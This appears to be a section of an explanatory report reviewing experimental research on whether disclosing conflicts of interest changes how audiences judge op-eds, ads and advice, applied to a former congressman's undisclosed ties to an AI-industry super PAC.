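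Disclosing an interest in an op-ed is easy. When the conservative outlet The Daily Wire published Leamer's article on the AI race, it identified him beside the article as executive director of Build American AI. The Washington Reporter could have described Rose's role just as briefly if he already held it, and it could still add a note to the op-ed, as NBC did with its article.

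## Does disclosure change what an audience believes?

Experiments show that op-eds can change readers' minds, and that naming the donors behind a political advertisement can weaken it a little. Whether a note about Rose's role would have changed how people judged his op-ed or interviews is much less certain. No known experiment has tested disclosure in a cable news interview. Some studies of advice from people with conflicts of interest found that disclosure left listeners worse off or made the writer seem more trustworthy.

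### Do op-eds persuade?

Coppock, Ekins and Kirby (2018), in *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion*, tested five published op-eds that argued for libertarian policies, such as a flat tax. They randomly assigned each participant to read one op-ed or none, then asked everyone the same policy questions. One sample was 3,571 people from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks. The other was an "elite" sample of 2,181 people who worked in or around politics, including congressional staff, journalists and think tank scholars. These counts come from *Errata On Coppock, Ekins and Kirby (2018)*, which corrects several slips in the paper without changing its conclusions.

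All five op-eds moved the online readers towards the writer's view, by 0.43 to 0.92 points on a seven-point scale. On a measure that combined several questions, the average shift was 0.52 standard deviations for the online sample and 0.28 for the elite sample. If half of the online participants who read nothing agreed with a writer, about 70% of those who read the op-ed did. The gain among the elites was about 12 percentage points. The elite results were also less consistent, since two of the four op-eds had a significant effect on only one of the two measures.

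The effects had shrunk by about half after ten days. In the online sample, which the researchers contacted again after 30 days, the effects barely shrank further. The researchers suggest that some of the initial effect came from having just thought about the subject, and that the lasting part came from what readers had learned.

The largest shift in both samples came from a USA Today article headlined "Wall Street Offers Very Real Benefits". Online participants who had not read it rated their confidence in bankers and brokers at 2.6 out of 7, and reading it raised the rating by 0.92 points. The article is the closest match to Rose's op-ed because both writers defended an industry that much of the public distrusts.

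These figures probably overstate what happens outside an experiment, where people can skip an article that bores or annoys them. Coppock and colleagues estimate that even a very successful op-ed reaches about 0.2% of American adults. If it changed the minds of a tenth of them, national opinion would move by 0.02 percentage points. But Rose was writing for lawmakers, and an op-ed can matter in Congress without reaching many people. The paper cites earlier research that found lawmakers passing op-eds around during debates to win over colleagues.

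Every op-ed in the experiment kept its original author line, including the writer's position and affiliation, so the experiment did not test the effect of disclosure. Scholars at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, wrote four of the five. The articles still persuaded people with that affiliation shown, although they might have been more persuasive without it. Cato also employed two of the three researchers and paid the online participants. That gave it an interest in the result, but the researchers disclosed this in the paper, and Cato had agreed to publication whatever the findings were.

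### Advertisements from unfamiliar groups

Experiments on political advertising come closer to testing disclosure, because they change what viewers know about the sponsor while keeping the message the same. The three experiments in *Attacks without consequence?* (Dowling and Wichowsky, 2015) showed people the same negative advertisement with different sponsors. Candidates did better when a party or, especially, an outside group made the attack for them. Voters tend to punish a candidate for attacking an opponent, but many did not connect the candidate with the group's advertisement.

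Voters also have no record to hold against an unfamiliar group, so they may have only its name to go on. *Reading the Fine Print*, an article on issue advertising, describes how campaigns pick names that suggest a movement of ordinary citizens, such as "Californians Against Higher Taxes". In a policy brief on a set of randomised experiments, Lesenyie reports that people generally found unknown groups credible and accepted their advice, and that a name like "Citizens for Safety" could deceive them. In most cases, adding a standard notice that named the sponsor made no difference.

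Naming an outside group's donors can reduce the advantage its attack ads have over a candidate's. *Does It Matter Who's Behind the Curtain?* (2013), an experiment by Dowling and Wichowsky, found that people supported the attacked candidate more after they saw who had funded the group behind the attack. In *Sponsorship, Disclosure, and Donors* (2015), Ridout, Franz and Fowler used a fictional campaign ad and found that an attack from an unknown group worked better than one from a candidate, but the two were equally effective once viewers learned about the group's donors. Under disclosure, groups funded by small donors did no better than groups funded by large ones.

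A larger follow-up found weaker effects. In *Examining the Effect of Disclaimer Options on the Effectiveness of Group Advertising* (2016), Dowling, Fowler and colleagues showed 2,020 people recruited on Mechanical Turk a professionally made attack ad against a fictional state senator, Mike Erickson. Some versions had an ordinary notice naming the sponsor, "USA Forward". Others had a notice that listed the group's top donors and the millions they had given, or one saying that the group "does not disclose the identity of its donors". The remaining versions discussed in the paper named the opposing candidate as the sponsor or had no notice.

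The attack lowered Erickson's rating by more than one point on a five-point scale in every version. The top-donor notice reduced the damage slightly, but not by a statistically significant amount compared with no notice. People who saw it were more willing to vote for him than people who saw the notice about undisclosed donors, which had little effect on the attack. The researchers thought the notice about undisclosed donors might be too subtle for the average voter. They also noted that the advertisement itself complained about "special interests", which could have made people think about outside money whichever notice they saw.

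The fictional donors included "Telanova Technologies" and a man named Ted Clayton, whose names gave viewers little idea of what they wanted. A notice naming a familiar industry with an obvious interest in the election could have a larger effect. But according to Pacific Standard's *Five Studies*, Dowling and Wichowsky cautioned that more disclosure of a group's interests "may not completely offset the group advantage".

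The name "Leading the Future" is pleasant but uninformative. If the Washington Reporter had described Rose as "an adviser to Leading the Future", it would have been accurate, but many readers would not have learned of his tie to the AI industry. To give readers the kind of information that had an effect in the donor experiments, the Reporter would have needed to say that AI investors and executives fund the group.

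### When disclosure leads to worse advice

In the donor experiments, the message stayed the same whether or not viewers saw who had paid for it, but a person who discloses a conflict can also change what they say. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, found that advisers gave more biased advice when they had to disclose a conflict, and that the people they advised did not discount the advice enough.

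Cain's doctoral dissertation describes how the researchers recruited 147 students at Carnegie Mellon University, made some of them advisers and asked the others to estimate the value of the coins in six jars. Advisers could examine each jar closely and knew that it held between $10 and $30. Estimators read an adviser's suggestion, saw the jar for about ten seconds from three feet away, and then wrote down an estimate. They earned up to $5 for accuracy.

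In one group, advisers also earned more when the estimator was accurate. In the other two, they earned more when the estimator guessed too high, up to $5.50 for an answer more than $5 above the true value. Only one of these two groups disclosed the conflict, in large bold type directly under the adviser's suggestion. The table shows the averages.

| | Adviser rewarded for accuracy | Adviser rewarded for high answers, undisclosed | Adviser rewarded for high answers, disclosed |
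|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's answer | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Disclosure raised the conflicted advisers' average suggestion by $4.00, although their private estimates hardly changed. Estimators discounted the advice more when the conflict was disclosed, answering an average of $6.02 below the suggestions, compared with $3.35 without disclosure. This additional discount of $2.67 was smaller than the $4.00 increase in the suggestions, so the average answer rose by $1.33. Estimators would have had to discount the advice by $7.35 to give the same average answer as the group that did not know about the conflict.

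The increases in exaggeration and in estimators' errors were statistically significant, but the increases in discounting and in the average answer were not. The fall in estimators' earnings narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance.

The jars were also a flawed test. Participants tended to undervalue them, so an inflated suggestion could accidentally bring someone closer to the true value, and sensibly discounting it could take them further away. The jars' true average value was $18.16, almost exactly the average answer under disclosure, but individual answers were further off because they varied more.

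Cain and the same colleagues avoided this problem in a second experiment, in which 261 people estimated the sale prices of four houses in Pittsburgh. Each estimator kept the same adviser for all four rounds, and the advisers wrote their disclosures by hand. The houses had sold for about $175,000 to $200,000. Conflicted advisers suggested an average of $236,137 without disclosure and $255,394 with it. This time disclosure made estimators discount the advice significantly more, but they still earned over a third less per house than without disclosure.

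Sah (2019), in *Understanding the (perverse) effects of disclosing conflicts of interest*, repeated the house price task and again found that disclosure made advisers more biased, but found little or no effect on the estimates of the people they advised. But when the results of the two studies were combined, the people advised were financially worse off with disclosure.

Cain gives two reasons why advisers might exaggerate more after disclosing a conflict of interest. They may inflate their advice because they expect listeners to discount it. They may also feel less guilty about misleading someone they have warned, an effect psychologists call moral licensing.

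Listeners find it hard to ignore a number once they have heard it. In another experiment described in the dissertation, 112 students answered questions such as the size of the US population after seeing a figure that was 50% too high or too low. Some read a warning that the figure came from a person who wanted their answer to be artificially high or low, but the warnings had no significant effect.

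Unlike the student advisers, who were anonymous and whose earnings depended directly on misleading one listener, Rose has a public reputation to protect, and there is no evidence that his income depends on what audiences believe. In *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms*, Sah found that disclosure typically reduced bias among real financial and medical advisers, whose professions often expect them to put clients first. Disclosure made amateurs playing the role of an adviser more biased when giving financial advice and less biased when giving medical advice.

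Political commentators don't have a duty to viewers like the duty to a client, and viewers expect a guest from a campaign group to take a side. Political commentary may therefore be closer to the settings where disclosure increased bias, though none of these experiments tested it.

Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, question the more encouraging results, arguing that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying. Outside the laboratory, people with conflicts of interest often believe what they say. A reader who learned about Rose's role would still not know whether it had affected his view of AI, or by how much.

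### Disclosure as a sign of honesty or expertise

Disclosing a conflict of interest in written commentary can increase readers' trust, the opposite of what supporters of disclosure expect. *Conflict of interest disclosure as an expertise cue* (Sah, Malaviya and Thompson, 2018) found that readers of a blog post that disclosed a conflict trusted the blogger more than readers of a post that did not, and thought better of both the recommendation and the sponsor. They seem to have treated the connection as a sign that the blogger knew the subject. The effect weakened when readers stopped to think about the disclosure.

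People may also take disclosure as evidence of honesty. *Disclosures About Disclosures* (Taha and Petrocelli, 2015) tested a remedy in which advisers disclosed their conflict and said the law required them to disclose it. Listeners then discounted the advice more, presumably because they no longer gave the adviser credit for volunteering the information. No law required Rose to mention Leading the Future, so audiences could reasonably have given him that credit if he had mentioned it.

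The blog result is also relevant to the parenting influencers who labelled their posts as advertisements without naming Build American AI. It suggests that naming the group might not have made their followers more sceptical. But the result may not apply to a political group, which provokes stronger feelings than most commercial sponsors.

More recent evidence suggests that a blunter disclosure can work. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), a preregistered experiment on policy issues, found that chatbots were less persuasive when people were told that the chatbots were intended to persuade. On average, participants agreed more strongly that organisations using such an approach should be publicly accountable than that these organisations were untrustworthy.

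A statement of intent gives the audience the motive, whereas a donor list or job title leaves people to infer it. This may explain why the chatbot disclosure worked when many sponsor notices did not, though it doesn't explain why the warnings failed in Cain's population experiment. People may also react differently to a machine than to a former congressman. No experiment from 2025 or 2026 is known to have tested a similar disclosure in op-eds, television commentary or paid influencer posts.

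### Rose's op-ed and interviews

Rose's op-ed could plausibly have made some readers more favourable to AI, and a fuller author line could have strengthened or weakened that effect. Rose is known for his military service and his time in Congress, so a reader skimming the piece might have taken an advisory job in the AI industry as a sign that he understood the technology. A reader who considered who funds Leading the Future would have been more likely to discount his argument. The Washington Reporter's conservative readers might also have reacted differently from the online volunteers in most of these studies.

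Researchers could test the effect of disclosure by giving people the same op-ed with different author lines. One group would see Rose described only as a former congressman, a second would also see that he advised Leading the Future, and a third would also see that AI investors and executives fund the group. Asking readers for their views on AI regulation immediately and again a month later would show whether the wording mattered and whether any effect lasted.

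The experiments apply less well to the television interviews. The advertising studies mostly tested attacks by groups that viewers had never heard of, whereas Rose appeared under his own name and praised people. Researchers could measure bias in the coin jar and house experiments because the jars and houses had a correct value, but there is no such value for Rose's claim that some candidates are "phenomenal public servants".

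Disclosure might even have misled viewers of those interviews. If MS NOW had introduced Rose as an adviser to an AI super PAC just before he praised Luke Bronin and Cait Conley, some viewers would probably have assumed the industry supported them, although Think Big reported no spending on either.

The advertising experiments would be more relevant to an interview about Alex Bores, whom Think Big attacked under a name that does not mention AI, but Rose is not known to have given such an interview.
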